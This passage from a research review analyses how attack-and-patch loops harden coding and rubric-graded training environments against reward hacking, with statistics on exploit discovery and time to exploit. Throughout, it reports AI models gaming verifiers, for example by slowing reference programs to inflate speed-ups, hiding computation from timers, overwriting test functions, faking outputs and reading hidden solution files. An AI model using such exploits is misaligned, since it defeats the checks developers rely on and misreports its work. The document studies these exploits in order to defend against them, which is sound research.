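| Iteration 11 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Iteration 13 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The jump at iteration 5 comes from a later edit, not from a patch that reopened old exploits. On KernelBench, the loop checked each patch against a single reference solution, which never used the standard method for submitting custom code to the graphics processor. The patches gradually blocked that method. The loop's original verifiers from iterations 5, 8 and 13 rejected every honest attempt by either model.

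Zhong and colleagues later fixed this. They showed the patching model an honest solution that had failed, asked it to relax the defences responsible, and applied the same change to the other revisions. The table covers these relaxed revisions. Before the change, Gemini's attacks on iteration 5 succeeded 5 per cent of the time with hints and never without them, so the over-strict defences had been blocking attacks as well as honest solutions. Relaxing them let both through again. By iteration 8, the same change restored the honest solutions without letting any attacks through, which suggests that the newer patches blocked attacks more selectively.

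The jump also occurred with only one attacker. At iteration 5, Opus 4.7's attacks succeeded 15 per cent of the time with hints and 2 per cent without, whether or not the relaxation was applied. Neither version of that revision provides much evidence about convergence, because one accepted no honest work and the other did not exist while the loop was running.

The loop briefly corrected the problem on its own. At iteration 11, the patching model tested its own solution, which failed, so it narrowed the defence. Gemini's legitimate solve rate rose to 94 per cent, but Opus 4.7's rose only to 22 per cent, because another defence still blocked the programming style Opus tended to use. Over the next two iterations, the loop re-imported the broader defence from other tasks, and both rates returned to zero. Measuring the legitimate solve rate with only one model can therefore miss a serious problem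 for another.

With the relaxation, the KernelBench result is good evidence that faults in shared code run out. The final verifier for the matrix task combined defences from 13 other tasks, and none of the code came from the matrix task itself.

### A weaker result on Terminal-Bench

Zhong and colleagues also ran the loop on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, which are much more varied. This time a language model attempted the task honestly after each patch. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 39 to 17 per cent without hints and from 50 to 39 per cent with hints. Its legitimate solve rate also fell, from 76 to 65 per cent.

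A sensible patch can narrow a task, as the lost honest solutions show. One task is to debug a logistic regression program. Attackers had faked the convergence signal, so the patching model added tests that compare the program's gradients with those of a reference. These tests stopped the fakes but also rejected honest solutions that had changed the quantity being minimised, for example by adding a standard penalty on large coefficients.

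Some of the fall in attack success could be due to the verifier rejecting more solutions of every kind, including legitimate ones. The legitimate solve rate fell by about one seventh. If attack success had fallen in the same proportion, the unhinted rate would have gone from 39 to about 34 per cent and the hinted rate from 50 to about 43. On this rough assumption, general strictness accounts for a quarter of the improvement against unhinted attacks and two-thirds of the improvement against hinted ones. The patches clearly had a specific effect on the exploits that models find for themselves, but the evidence that they did much about the published ones is weaker.

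In the variant of the loop where the attacker could not read the verifier, patching raised the success rate of hinted attacks from 43 to 51 per cent. These figures exclude solutions that a judge classed as honest. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this attacker never tried the kinds of exploit in the hints, so the patches left those open while adding code that the exploits could use.

### Deciding that the search is over

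An attacker's failure to find exploits can be a misleading sign of convergence, as Zhong and colleagues' comparisons on KernelBench show. In the simplest version of their loop, the attacker could not read the verifier and the tasks did not share patches. At iteration 2 the attacker failed three times in a row, and the loop marked the task as robust. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks on that revision still succeeded 52 per cent of the time with hints and 20 per cent without. For Opus 4.7 the figures were 44 and 61 per cent, the same as before any patching.

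The full version of the loop had the opposite problem. Its attacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended, although neither held-out model had succeeded since iteration 8. Because it had access to the source code, the attacker found faults that the others never reached. On one task, it twice inflated its speed-up by slowing down the reference program, which none of 49 attacks without the source code did.

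The other versions fell in between. With shared patches but no access to the verifier, the search ended at iteration 5, and held-out success rates were between 0 and 6 per cent. With access to the verifier but no shared patches, it ended at iteration 8, and the rates were between 0 and 2 per cent. The searches that ended sooner left more exploits unpatched, so an early end is better evidence of a weak attacker than of a strong verifier.

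Zeng and colleagues use a stricter rule, which requires three failed attacks, at least one accepted patch, and no earlier attack that earned the reward on the same revision. The result still depends on the attacker. On a KernelBench task that asks for the average of a large array, their loop made five successful patches and then marked the task as robust, but Opus 5 found another exploit. It moved the calculation from the GPU to the CPU, where the timing tool did not measure it. On a SETA task about managing computer processes, the loop stopped after four patches, and Opus 5 then failed in all three of its attempts with the source code.

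An independent attacker could also show whether the Xiaomi team's exploit search for MiMo-V2.6 ended because no exploits were left or because the agent could not find the remaining ones.

### An apparent floor and a slow decline

The longest series of measurements with a held-out attacker comes from Zeng and colleagues' loop on Terminal-Bench. The loop used GPT-5.6-Luna to attack and patch, and the held-out attacker in the table below is the stronger Opus 5. Opus 5 made three attempts on each of the 102 tasks at every saved revision, so each figure is based on about 306 attempts. At iteration 0, the verifier was already in its separate sandbox but the loop had made no patches. The columns headed "fall" give the average drop per iteration since the previous row, in percentage points.

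| Iteration | Unhinted attacks | Fall | Verifier-aware attacks | Fall | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | – | 96.1% | – | 94.4% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 5.9 | 76.8% | 9.7 | 92.8% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 1.7 | 72.9% | 1.3 | 91.8% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 0.1 | 67.0% | 1.2 | 91.5% |
| 15 | 12.1% | 0.1 | 63.1% | 0.8 | 91.2% |

The success rate of unhinted attacks seems to level off at about 12 per cent by iteration 5. When the same model has the source code, its success rate is still falling after 15 iterations, but from a very high level. At the latest pace of 0.8 points per iteration, it would take about 80 more iterations to reach zero, and the pace has been slowing. The legitimate solve rate falls by only 3 points over the whole run, so over-strict patches cannot explain much of either decline.

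The two curves differ less clearly in relative terms. Over the last five iterations, the unhinted rate fell by 5 per cent of its value and the verifier-aware rate by 6 per cent. Both could be declining at a similar slow pace, and the unhinted curve may look flat only because it is so much lower. The unhinted rate's fall from 12.7 to 12.1 per cent amounts to about two fewer successful attacks, which may well be chance.

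Even if the unhinted curve has levelled off, the floor may be due to the patching loop rather than the tasks. Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loop whose attacker could not read the verifier. Opus 5's unhinted success rate was 26.8 per cent after two iterations, 24.2 after both five and ten, and 25.8 after fifteen. The rate stayed near 25 per cent in that loop, but giving the loop's attacker the source code, with the same model doing the patching, cut it to half that level.

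The stopping rule contributes to such plateaus. Once the loop marks a task as robust, it stops patching it, and the same revision counts towards every later average. As more tasks stop changing, the curve must flatten, even if exploits remain. Restarting the loop on the final revisions with a stronger attacker would help show whether 12 per cent reflects the limits of the environments or only those of GPT-5.6-Luna.

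There is some evidence that attacking again after each patch helps. Zeng and colleagues also collected up to 15 successful attacks on the iteration 0 revision of each task and patched against all of them at once. With the usual checks on honest solutions, Opus 5's verifier-aware success rate was then 83.3 per cent, compared with 63.1 per cent after the full loop. Without the checks it was 72.5 per cent, but the legitimate solve rate fell to 83.0 per cent. One likely reason for the gap is that some exploits become worth trying only after a patch has closed an easier one. But the full loop cost six times as much ($153 compared with $25), so repetition may not explain the whole gap.

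### What the attacker knows

Information about the verifier affects success rates in these experiments more than most of the patches do. Before hardening, Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench succeeded 95.4 per cent of the time when it was given descriptions of published exploits and 69.9 per cent of the time without them. After hardening, the order reversed, with 5.2 per cent succeeding with the descriptions and 12.1 per cent without. The same reversal occurred with GPT-5.6-Sol. Zeng and colleagues suggest that fixed advice becomes less relevant as an environment changes, and an attacker that follows it may waste attempts on exploits that no longer work. Developers who test a patched environment only with known exploits are therefore likely to underestimate how exploitable it is.

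The gap is very large on KernelBench. Zeng and colleagues ran their loop on 53 of its tasks, this time with GPT-5.6-Terra as the attacking and patching model. Afterwards, none of Opus 5's attacks succeeded without the source code, whether or not it was given hints, but 81.1 per cent succeeded when it had the code. Whether patching has eliminated exploits from these tasks or barely begun to therefore depends on which attacker one considers relevant.

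Zhong and colleagues argue that the relevant attacker cannot see the verifier, because a model in training normally receives only the task and the workspace. This is a reasonable starting point, but the model makes many more than three attempts during training, and it can learn something from each reward about what the verifier accepts. If the environment is public, its verifier may also be in the model's training data. The risk during training probably falls between the unhinted and verifier-aware rates, but for KernelBench that range is too wide to be very useful.

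SETA is the most relevant of the three collections because it is meant for training models. On 155 SETA tasks, moving the verifier into a separate sandbox reduced the success rate of Opus 5's unhinted attacks from 90.1 to 62.8 per cent. The loop lowered it further to 35.1 per cent, nearly three times the final rate on Terminal-Bench. When given the source code, Opus 5 still succeeded 74.2 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's legitimate solve rate fell from 92.5 to 84.5 per cent.

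Many of the SETA exploits relied on shallow output checks, such as tests that accepted a fabricated report or a recovered file containing only the expected marker. A sandbox doesn't prevent these exploits, because the model submits the fake result the same way it would submit a real one. To prevent them, the verifier has to check the result more thoroughly, often with task-specific tests.

The 155 SETA tasks came from the 241 that Bercovich and colleagues had already listed as hackable, so these figures are not estimates for SETA as a whole. The Terminal-Bench sample also consisted of tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could exploit. Within the selected tasks, though, the remaining exploits are widespread. Across all three collections, Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks without the source code. After hardening, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them but succeeded at least once on the other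 94.

### Repairing a rubric instead of a program

A program can't check the results of some tasks, such as writing a medical summary or giving legal advice. A judging model may instead score the answer against a rubric, a weighted list of things the answer should or should not contain. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, applied a similar cycle of attack and repair to model-written rubrics.

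For each task, the attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer that satisfies as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The judge scores both, and the exploit's lead is its score minus the honest answer's. Unless the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher, a model rewrites the task and its rubric, and the attacker tries again. This process runs for at most two rounds before training.

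One task concerns an 82-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat, who needs protection against strokes but has a history of falls and bleeding. The original rubric gave credit for using a standard measure of stroke risk. The exploit was an answer that named the measure but gave the patient too few points for age. The repaired rubric checks the calculation.

Dai and colleagues report results for 2,796 tasks whose original rubrics the attacker had beaten. Repair reduced the exploit's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01, but at a lead of zero a useless answer still scores as well as an honest one. The honest answer was ahead on 33 per cent of the tasks after repair, compared with 0.1 per cent before, and it reached the required margin on 22 per cent. On the other two-thirds of the tasks, the useless answer still scored at least as well, so reinforcement learning, which compares answers to the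 same task, would have no tendency to favour the honest one.

The way Dai and colleagues selected rewrites also guaranteed part of the decline. They adopted a rewrite only if a new attack had a smaller lead against it than before, and when no rewrite met their target, they took the one with the largest drop in that lead. Each measurement depends on a single exploit and a single honest answer, so this procedure favours rewrites that happened to be tested with a weak attack as well as those that were really better. A further attack not used in the selection would give a fairer estimate.

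Dai and colleagues had a similar result when they patched rubrics later, during training. After the first patch to a rubric, the same attacker, which could read the new rubric, found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84 per cent). Getting around the patch therefore did not require a stronger model.

Training with the attacks and repairs nevertheless produced a better model. It scored 0.533 on HealthBench Professional, a set of medical tasks written by physicians, compared with 0.506 for the model trained without them. This suggests that patches can help training long before an attacker runs out of exploits. The repairs may not account for the whole gain, though, because Dai and colleagues also used the exploits to improve the instructions for writing later tasks.

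## Number of new exploits found at each revision

The discovery count is the number of distinct exploits that an attacker first finds on a given revision, divided by the search effort. It measures the variety of exploits over time, which the attack success rate does not show. A success rate of 10 per cent can mean that one exploit works in a tenth of attempts, or that the attacker keeps finding different ones. A single patch might bring the rate to zero in the first case but would change it very little in the second.

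### Search effort

Without the division, the count can fall just because people have stopped looking, as in this invented example.

| | Attack attempts | New exploits | New exploits per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 0 | 600 | 12 | 2 |
| Revision 1 | 300 | 6 | 2 |
| Revision 2 | 100 | 3 | 3 |

The number of new exploits fell by three-quarters from revision 0 to revision 2, but the team also made only a sixth as many attempts. The number of new exploits per attempt therefore rose.

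Even the corrected figures can mislead, because early attempts tend to find the easy exploits and later ones mostly repeat them. A short search therefore looks more productive per attempt than a long one. If the first 100 attempts on revision 0 had already found seven of its 12 exploits, the fair comparison would be between those seven and the later revision's three, and the environment would have improved after all. Comparing equal amounts of search on every revision is safest.

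The patching procedure also limits what the count can measure. In the loop that Zhong and colleagues built, the attacker stops at its first success on a task so that another model can patch the verifier. Each round of attacks therefore adds at most one exploit per task, however many remain. If every patch works, every later success must use a new exploit, so the number of new exploits per attempt equals the attack success rate. The count adds information only if it also records what kind of exploit each success used, which requires someone to decide which exploits are the same.

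### What counts as distinct

The dataset of Bercovich and colleagues groups 3,632 successful attacks on 331 tasks into 11 broad strategy categories, which can overlap. The largest category, with 2,243 attacks, contains solutions that pass the tests but do no real work. The smallest, with 38, contains exploits that the model presents as legitimate. Someone reading the attacks in random order would probably see all 11 categories within the first few hundred, and the count of categories would then stop rising. The count of exploitable tasks would rise for longer, and it would rise again whenever someone added tasks to the collection.

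Counts of exploitable tasks differ between papers. Zhong and colleagues report 3,632 successful attacks across 323 tasks, while Zeng and colleagues report the same number of attacks across 409. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Zhong and colleagues list 13 of the 89 tasks as exploitable and Zeng and colleagues list 47. Duplicate tasks cannot explain that gap, so the criteria probably differ.

One could count faults in the code instead. *BenchShield* (2026) compares a weakness in an environment to a software vulnerability, which may be only one link in a successful exploit. If there are two ways to reach a protected file and three ways to benefit from that access, there are five faults but six possible exploits. Closing one route to the file leaves four faults and three possible exploits.

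A fixed list of categories can cause a study to miss new exploits. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* has six categories, and the paper acknowledges that its detection rules may miss new strategies from future models. A study that relied only on such rules would never record a seventh kind of exploit.

A definition that suits patching better counts a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not stop it. This is one of the options Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) offer in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, which asks how developers can tell when they have tested an AI system enough. Under this definition, the count depends on how broad the fixes are, so developers who write narrow patches will record more new exploits in the same environment. For example, breaking a blue vase is a new exploit if the existing rule only forbids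 breaking white vases, but not if it forbids breaking any vase.

### The chance that the next exploit is new

Once the kinds are settled, methods from ecology can estimate how many remain to be found. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, adapted them to fuzzing, in which a program tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest wants to know how likely the next insect is to belong to an unknown species, and a software tester has the same question about program behaviour. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

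P(new) ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of samples and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once.

For exploits, the samples are successful attacks. Suppose that among 40 successes, 12 kinds of exploit appear once each, three kinds appear twice each, and three kinds account for the other 22. The estimated chance that the next success is of a new kind is 12/40, or 0.30. This is because a success picked at random from the 40 has a 30 per cent chance of being of a kind that does not appear among the other 39, and the next success is in almost the same position relative to the 40.

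This estimate applies to successes, not attempts. If the 40 successes took 400 attempts, the chance that the next attempt finds a new kind of exploit is 12/400, or 3 per cent.

A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a low estimate of how many kinds remain unseen. It is *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. In the example, it gives 144/6 = 24 unseen kinds, in addition to the 18 already known. Both estimates depend heavily on what counts as a kind. If a reviewer decided that eight of the 12 rare kinds were rewordings of common ones, *f*₁ would drop to 4, the chance of novelty to 0.10 and the number of unseen kinds to about 3. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups text items by the words they share, which leaves paraphrases separate, so it treats its estimates as upper bounds on novelty.

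Forty successes are also far too few for a firm guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites an error bound that holds for any mix of kinds. At 95 per cent confidence, the error is at most

1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln 80 / *n*).

For *n* = 40 this comes to 0.83, so the true chance could be anything from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes about 2,600 successes, and few studies of exploits have that many on a single revision. Typical errors are smaller than these worst-case figures.

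When an attacker finds no exploits, the formula has no successes to count. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to get round this in ordinary software by estimating the chance of any new behaviour, harmless or not. An error would be a new behaviour, so it cannot be more likely than that. If 1,000 failed attacks included 20 approaches that appeared only once, the next attack would have about a 2 per cent chance of trying something new. A successful exploit should be even less likely, provided that approaches that have failed keep failing.

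### Why patches and new models break the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that each success is an independent draw from an unchanging mix of exploits. A new model changes the mix, because it tends to use different exploits and may reach some that its predecessor could not.

A patch changes the mix of successful exploits even if the attacker stays the same. Suppose a patch blocks the most common exploit in the example, which accounted for ten of the 40 successes, and the attempts that relied on it now fail. Because only three-quarters of the successes remain, the chance that the next success is of a new kind rises from 0.30 to 0.30/0.75, or 0.40, even though the environment has become harder to exploit. The chance that an attempt succeeds with a new kind of exploit stays at 3 per cent, which makes it the better figure to follow from one revision to the next.

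Patches can also create exploits. In the software-repair task where Zeng and colleagues saw a new attack follow each patch, the attacker disabled a public-library function that the tests used for comparisons. The patching model replaced it with its own function, which the next attack overwrote. No sample from before the patch could have included this attack, because the function it overwrote did not exist yet. The patching model then wrote the comparisons directly into the tests, which left no separate function to overwrite.

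Training can also make the estimate too low. A model in reinforcement learning repeats whatever has earned reward, so its successes may soon consist of one or two exploits. The estimate then drops towards zero, even though the model has hardly explored the alternatives. Although fuzzers also adapt their search, Böhme found the estimates reasonably accurate in a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing on six open-source programs. But the fuzzer in those tests favours inputs that trigger new behaviour, whereas training favours behaviour that has already earned reward. The programs also stayed the same throughout, unlike an environment that is being patched.

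A deeper problem with these methods is that a fitted curve heading for zero is no evidence that patching will bring the rate of new exploits to zero, because the model behind the curve allows no other outcome. Li and colleagues prove that if outputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution over a countable set, the chance of a new failure never rises and eventually falls to zero, though this may take arbitrarily long.

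The methods are more useful for deciding when to stop testing a single version. Developers who check a confidence limit repeatedly and stop as soon as it looks good will stop too early more often than the stated confidence level suggests. Li and colleagues provide an upper limit that stays valid however often developers check it. Developers would need to start again if they switched to a new model or if a patch changed what the attacker does.

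### A hundred iterations of patching

The main long-run evidence on discovery comes from five of Liu and colleagues' simulated regulations, which they patched over 100 iterations instead of the usual ten. They train Qwen3-30B-A3B, and use Gemini 3 Flash to identify the actions in each strategy, simulate the consequences, calculate a score and write the patches. A valid strategy that complies with every patch earns at least 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it beats the best score so far and up to 1 more for its rank within the group.

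The table gives the results after 100 iterations. The pass rate is presumably the share of strategies that complied with every patch.

| Rule system | Distinct loopholes | Loopholes per 100 attempts | Iteration with the best score | Pass rate at the last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | 65 | 10.8 | 0 | 17% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 10.7 | 12 | 0% |
| US federal procurement | 46 | 7.7 | 50 | 0% |
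| Credit cards | 32 | 5.3 | 1 | 0% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 2.0 | 36 | 0% |

The figures per 100 attempts assume six strategies per iteration, as in the shorter runs. The pass rate of 17 per cent, or one in six, fits that assumption. Loopholes kept accumulating until the end, but these totals do not show whether the pace slowed.

The researchers attribute the lack of stability to the patches themselves, because each patch changes which strategies earn reward and pushes the model towards subtler loopholes. But in four of the five systems, none of the strategies in the last iteration passed, which suggests that the patches were working. Six attempts are too few to be sure, since a true pass rate of 10 per cent would produce six failures in a row about half the time. The patches may also have become too strict. By the end, the model had to comply with between 12 and 58 accumulated rules,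 and Liu and colleagues report no legitimate solve rate, so honest strategies may have been failing as well.

The reward formula may have prolonged the discovery of new exploits. A strategy that complied with the patches earned at least 0.5 even if its simulated outcome was poor, so the model could keep earning reward by producing compliant variants of ideas that no longer worked well. A coding verifier that gives nothing for a failed exploit would not create this incentive.

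It is also unclear how many of the loopholes are distinct. For their novelty measures, Liu and colleagues discard a strategy if the similarity between its text and an earlier strategy's scores above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. If they counted loopholes the same way, a thoroughly reworded strategy could be counted as a new loophole. For the airline system, they list ten historical amendments, each of which closed a real loophole, and the 100-iteration run found strategies that matched seven of them. That run therefore found 65 loopholes by one count, but only seven by another, plus any that the amendments do not cover. One strategy can also contain several mechanisms, and an airline strategy that the researchers examine in detail contains enough to match nine of the ten amendments.

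Some of the later strategies in the drug-patent system were rewordings of earlier exploits, but the patches also addressed a series of separate loopholes. The first patches stopped drug companies from repeatedly obtaining 30-month delays to generic competitors, as Congress did in 2003. The next ones restricted payments to rivals for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to legal challenge in 2013. Later patches covered tactics such as moving patients to a slightly altered drug, which bills still before Congress would limit. The model may have known some of this history from its training data, which weakens the sequence as evidence that it can discover loopholes.

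### From regulations to code

Simulated regulations differ from coding environments in ways that make it easier for models to keep finding new exploits indefinitely. A model can get round their written patches by rewording a plan, but rewording doesn't affect a program that checks the result. The patches also never change how the simulator scores an outcome, and Liu and colleagues note that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward function. In a coding environment, a patch normally changes the program that assigns the reward.

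The model in the simulation also reads every patch before it writes a strategy, so it has an exact description of the boundaries. A model that trains in a coding environment usually has to infer them from its rewards, and its exploits have to work when they run. In the simulation, a strategy succeeds if another language model judges that it would work.

The simulation is closer to real training than the attack-and-patch loops in one respect, because the model learns from its successes while the patches accumulate. It probably resembles environments graded by a language model more than those graded by a program. The rubric experiments of Dai and colleagues also suggest this, since their attacker beat 84 per cent of newly patched rubrics. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measurement of real-world damage, which is a sensible limit on inferences about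 code.

### Faults that many tasks share

It is more reasonable to expect new exploits to run out when tasks share code. When Zhong and colleagues shared repairs across 100 KernelBench tasks, patching models working on 45 of the tasks contributed 171 changes to the shared store. The final verifier for the matrix task kept contributions from 15 of those changes, which the researchers group into six layers of defence, such as running the reference and submitted programs in separate processes. Without sharing, patching models on different tasks would have repeatedly found the same faults, and each fault would have been counted many times in per-task totals. Even with sharing, the loop's own attacker was finding new exploits after 14 iterations.

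*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, describes an exploit that appeared during training. A model learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which led the language model judging them to accept wrong answers. The developers added a check on message style that did not depend on the details of any task. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. The paper reports only this one exploit and repair, and does not measure how quickly new exploits were found.

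Models may also try only a few kinds of exploit. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, reports an audit of 1,300 runs in which models made 132 attempts to bypass the verifier. None earned a reward, and the attempts used a few recurring mechanisms. This suggests that models often start with the same few ideas, which developers can block in advance. The audit gives little indication of how many working exploits remain, because models in training would have a reason to try others once those ideas had failed.

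The exploits that Bercovich and colleagues collected are specific to individual tasks, so new exploits could stop appearing in the components that tasks share while still appearing at a steady rate in each new batch of tasks. Detecting this would require counting shared and task-specific faults separately.

### New mechanisms or new wordings

Replaying new exploits on older revisions can show where they came from. If an exploit found on revision 5 fails on revision 0, a patch probably created the opportunity, as happened with the comparison function. If it works on revision 0, the fault was there from the start, and the developers may already have tried to repair it. To check, they can repair the underlying mechanism and replay every exploit on their list. Exploits that all stop working after that repair are probably variants of the same one.

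Liu and colleagues pooled strategies from several search methods and, in each of five rounds, patched their regulations against the most common remaining loophole. Many seemingly independent strategies from an evolutionary search failed quickly as the patches accumulated, which suggests that they shared mechanisms. Strategies from reinforcement learning survived much longer. Liu and colleagues used a language model to judge which strategies survived, so these results are less certain than if they had replayed the strategies against a real verifier.

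If most new exploits are variants of an unrepaired fault, a few faults can produce a long list of exploits. The exploit rate might then barely change through dozens of narrow patches and drop sharply after one that repairs the fault itself, so slow early progress would not rule out convergence. If most new exploits come from separate faults that were present from the start, patching can still eliminate them, and the number of new exploits should fall as the same attacker repeats the same amount of search. If patches themselves create many of the new exploits, more patches of the same kind may not help, because the number of exploits stops falling once each patch adds as many as it removes.

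## Time and attempts needed to find an exploit

An environment can remain exploitable while its exploits become much harder to find. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts on one revision and 0.1 per cent on the next. Finding an exploit then takes 1,000 attempts on average, up from 20, but a test that only checks whether the environment is exploitable gives the same result both times. The difference matters to developers because a model that makes 200 attempts during training is almost certain to find an exploit in the first revision, but has only an 18 per cent chance in the second.

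### Units and unfinished searches

Time to exploit is the amount of search an attacker needs for its first success, counting the attempt that succeeds. Evaluators can measure it in attempts, tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), money or hours of expert work. The choice of unit can affect the result. For example, a patch that makes each attempt ten times as long raises the number of tokens but not the number of attempts. Measuring in money allows a comparison between models and people, but the result changes whenever a model's price does.

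If each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, finding an exploit takes 1/*p* attempts on average. But attempts are not always independent. In the patching loop that Zhong and colleagues built, an attacker that fails reads a summary of its failure before trying again, so three of these attempts are a more thorough search than three independent ones.

Many searches end only because the budget runs out. Evaluators need to record these as showing that the time to exploit is longer than the budget. Suppose an attacker makes ten searches of up to 50 attempts each. Two succeed, after three and five attempts, and the other eight find nothing. Dropping the eight failures gives an average of four attempts, which makes the environment look very easy to exploit. Treating each failure as a success on attempt 50 gives an average of about 41, which is still too low.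 If every attempt had the same chance of success, the best estimate would be the 408 total attempts divided by the two successes, or 204 attempts per exploit.

Even that estimate fails if some of the tasks searched have no exploit, because further search on them would never succeed. It is safer to report the share of searches that have succeeded after each number of attempts. In the example, this is 10 per cent after three attempts, 20 per cent after five and still 20 per cent after 50. The median number of attempts needed to find an exploit is therefore more than 50.

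*Hack-Verifiable Environments* includes a curve showing when models first use an exploit. Each of three models completed 20 runs of ten consecutive Wordle games, with a memory of the earlier games and a solution file hidden in the workspace. The models often played several games before first opening the file. The curve leaves out two other models that never used the exploit in this setting. A comparison of all five would have to count their runs as "longer than ten games". The models were playing to win and had not been told to look for exploits, so the delay reflects both their willingness to cheat and the difficulty of finding the file.

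Once a model had opened the file, it almost always opened it again in later games. A model that retains an exploit in memory, or that training has rewarded for using it, needs to find it only once. The time to the first success therefore matters more than the average time between successes.

### Fewer exploitable tasks or harder exploits

Zeng and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results can be used to estimate how much harder the remaining exploits became. Claude Opus 5 attacked each of 102 tasks three times without hints. Hardening cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent, and the share of tasks exploited at least once from 87.3 to 17.6 per cent. The success rate per attempt could have fallen because fewer tasks were exploitable, or because each exploitable task took more attempts.

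The gap between the two rates helps to separate these explanations, because it reflects how far the successes cluster on the same tasks. A simple model is that a share *f* of the tasks is exploitable, with probability *q* per attempt, and the rest are not exploitable at all. The two published rates are then

per attempt: *f* · *q*

per task: *f* · (1 − (1 − *q*)³).

Dividing the second by the first removes *f*. If *R* is the result, then *R* = 3 − 3*q* + *q*², and therefore

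*q* = (3 − √(4*R* − 3)) / 2.

Before hardening, *R* is 87.3/69.9, or about 1.25, which gives *q* = 0.79 and *f* = 0.88. After hardening, *R* is about 1.45, which gives *q* = 0.66 and *f* = 0.18. Zeng and colleagues do not calculate *q* and *f* themselves. These are rough estimates from their published rates, and they assume, for simplicity, that all exploitable tasks are equally easy to exploit. The table gives the same estimates for the revisions in between.

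| Revision | Success per attempt | Tasks exploited | *f* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 87.3% | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Separate sandbox, no patches | 30.1% | 47.1% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Iteration 2 | 18.3% | 28.4% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Iteration 5 | 13.1% | 19.6% | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Iteration 10 | 12.7% | 18.6% | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Iteration 15 | 12.1% | 17.6% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

On this model, hardening closed most of the tasks and made the others only slightly harder to exploit. The average search on an exploitable task took 1.3 attempts before hardening and 1.5 afterwards. The whole drop in *q* came from moving the verifier into its own sandbox. The patches that followed reduced *f* from 0.50 to 0.18 but did not lower *q* at all. (Its small rise from 0.60 to 0.66 may well be chance, since the last figure depends on only 18 tasks.)

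Two other attackers show the same pattern. For GPT-5.6-Sol, *f* fell from 0.74 on the original tasks to 0.14 after hardening, while *q* went from 0.59 to 0.56. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, *f* fell from 0.40 to 0.14, and *q* went from 0.57 to 0.60.

Patching worked differently on KernelBench when the attackers could read the verifier. Patches to the version with a separate sandbox reduced GPT-5.6-Sol's *q* from 0.97 to 0.67 but its *f* only from 1.00 to 0.94. Gemini's *q* fell from 0.78 to 0.52 and its *f* from 0.95 to 0.85. Most of the exploits still worked, but less reliably, as Zeng and colleagues also observe in comparing the two published rates. The average number of attempts needed on an exploitable task rose only slightly, to 1.5 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 1.9 for Gemini.

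### Tasks that only look closed

Three attempts per task cannot show that a task has no exploit. An exploit that works in 2 per cent of attempts has a 6 per cent chance of being found in three attempts and an 87 per cent chance in 100. The model above counts nearly all tasks with such an exploit as closed.

How much this matters depends on how exploitability varies across tasks, which we cannot determine from the two published rates. If tasks are either closed or exploitable with *q* = 0.66, 100 attempts per task would succeed on the same 18 per cent of tasks as three attempts. But the same two rates also fit a beta distribution, a standard curve for probabilities that vary from case to case, with many tasks that are hard but not impossible to exploit. In that case, 100 attempts per task would succeed on about 33 per cent of tasks. Extrapolating from three attempts to the number a model makes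 in training is therefore very unreliable.

Many tasks that appeared closed were still exploitable. On the final revision, Opus 5 exploited 73 of the 102 tasks when it could read the verifier's source code and 18 when it could not, so at least 55 tasks still had an exploit that it had not found in three attempts without the code.

Before hardening, Opus 5 had exploited 89 tasks without the source code, so at least 60 of those were among the 73 that remained exploitable with it. At most 18 of the 60 were still exploitable within three attempts without the code. On at least 42 tasks, hardening therefore left some exploit in place, but three attempts without the code did not find it. A yes-or-no test would record no progress on these tasks if run with the code and complete success if run without it. Neither version would show whether finding the next exploit would take five attempts or 5,000.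 Measuring that would require a much longer search.

### One exploit and 49 attempts without the source code

One attacker may find an exploit that another cannot. Zhong and colleagues gave attackers a KernelBench task that asks for a fast three-dimensional average-pooling program. Attackers with the source code twice found a way to slow down the reference program, which produced a reported speed-up of nearly 94,000 times. None of the 49 attempts without the code found this exploit.

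Zhong and colleagues point out that an attacker could work out the exploit without the source code, from the way speed-up is defined. The code made the exploit easier to find, but it is unclear how much easier, because they do not say how many attempts with source-code access it took to produce the two successes. Zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate of up to 6 per cent per attempt, so finding the exploit could take about 17 attempts on average, or it could take thousands.

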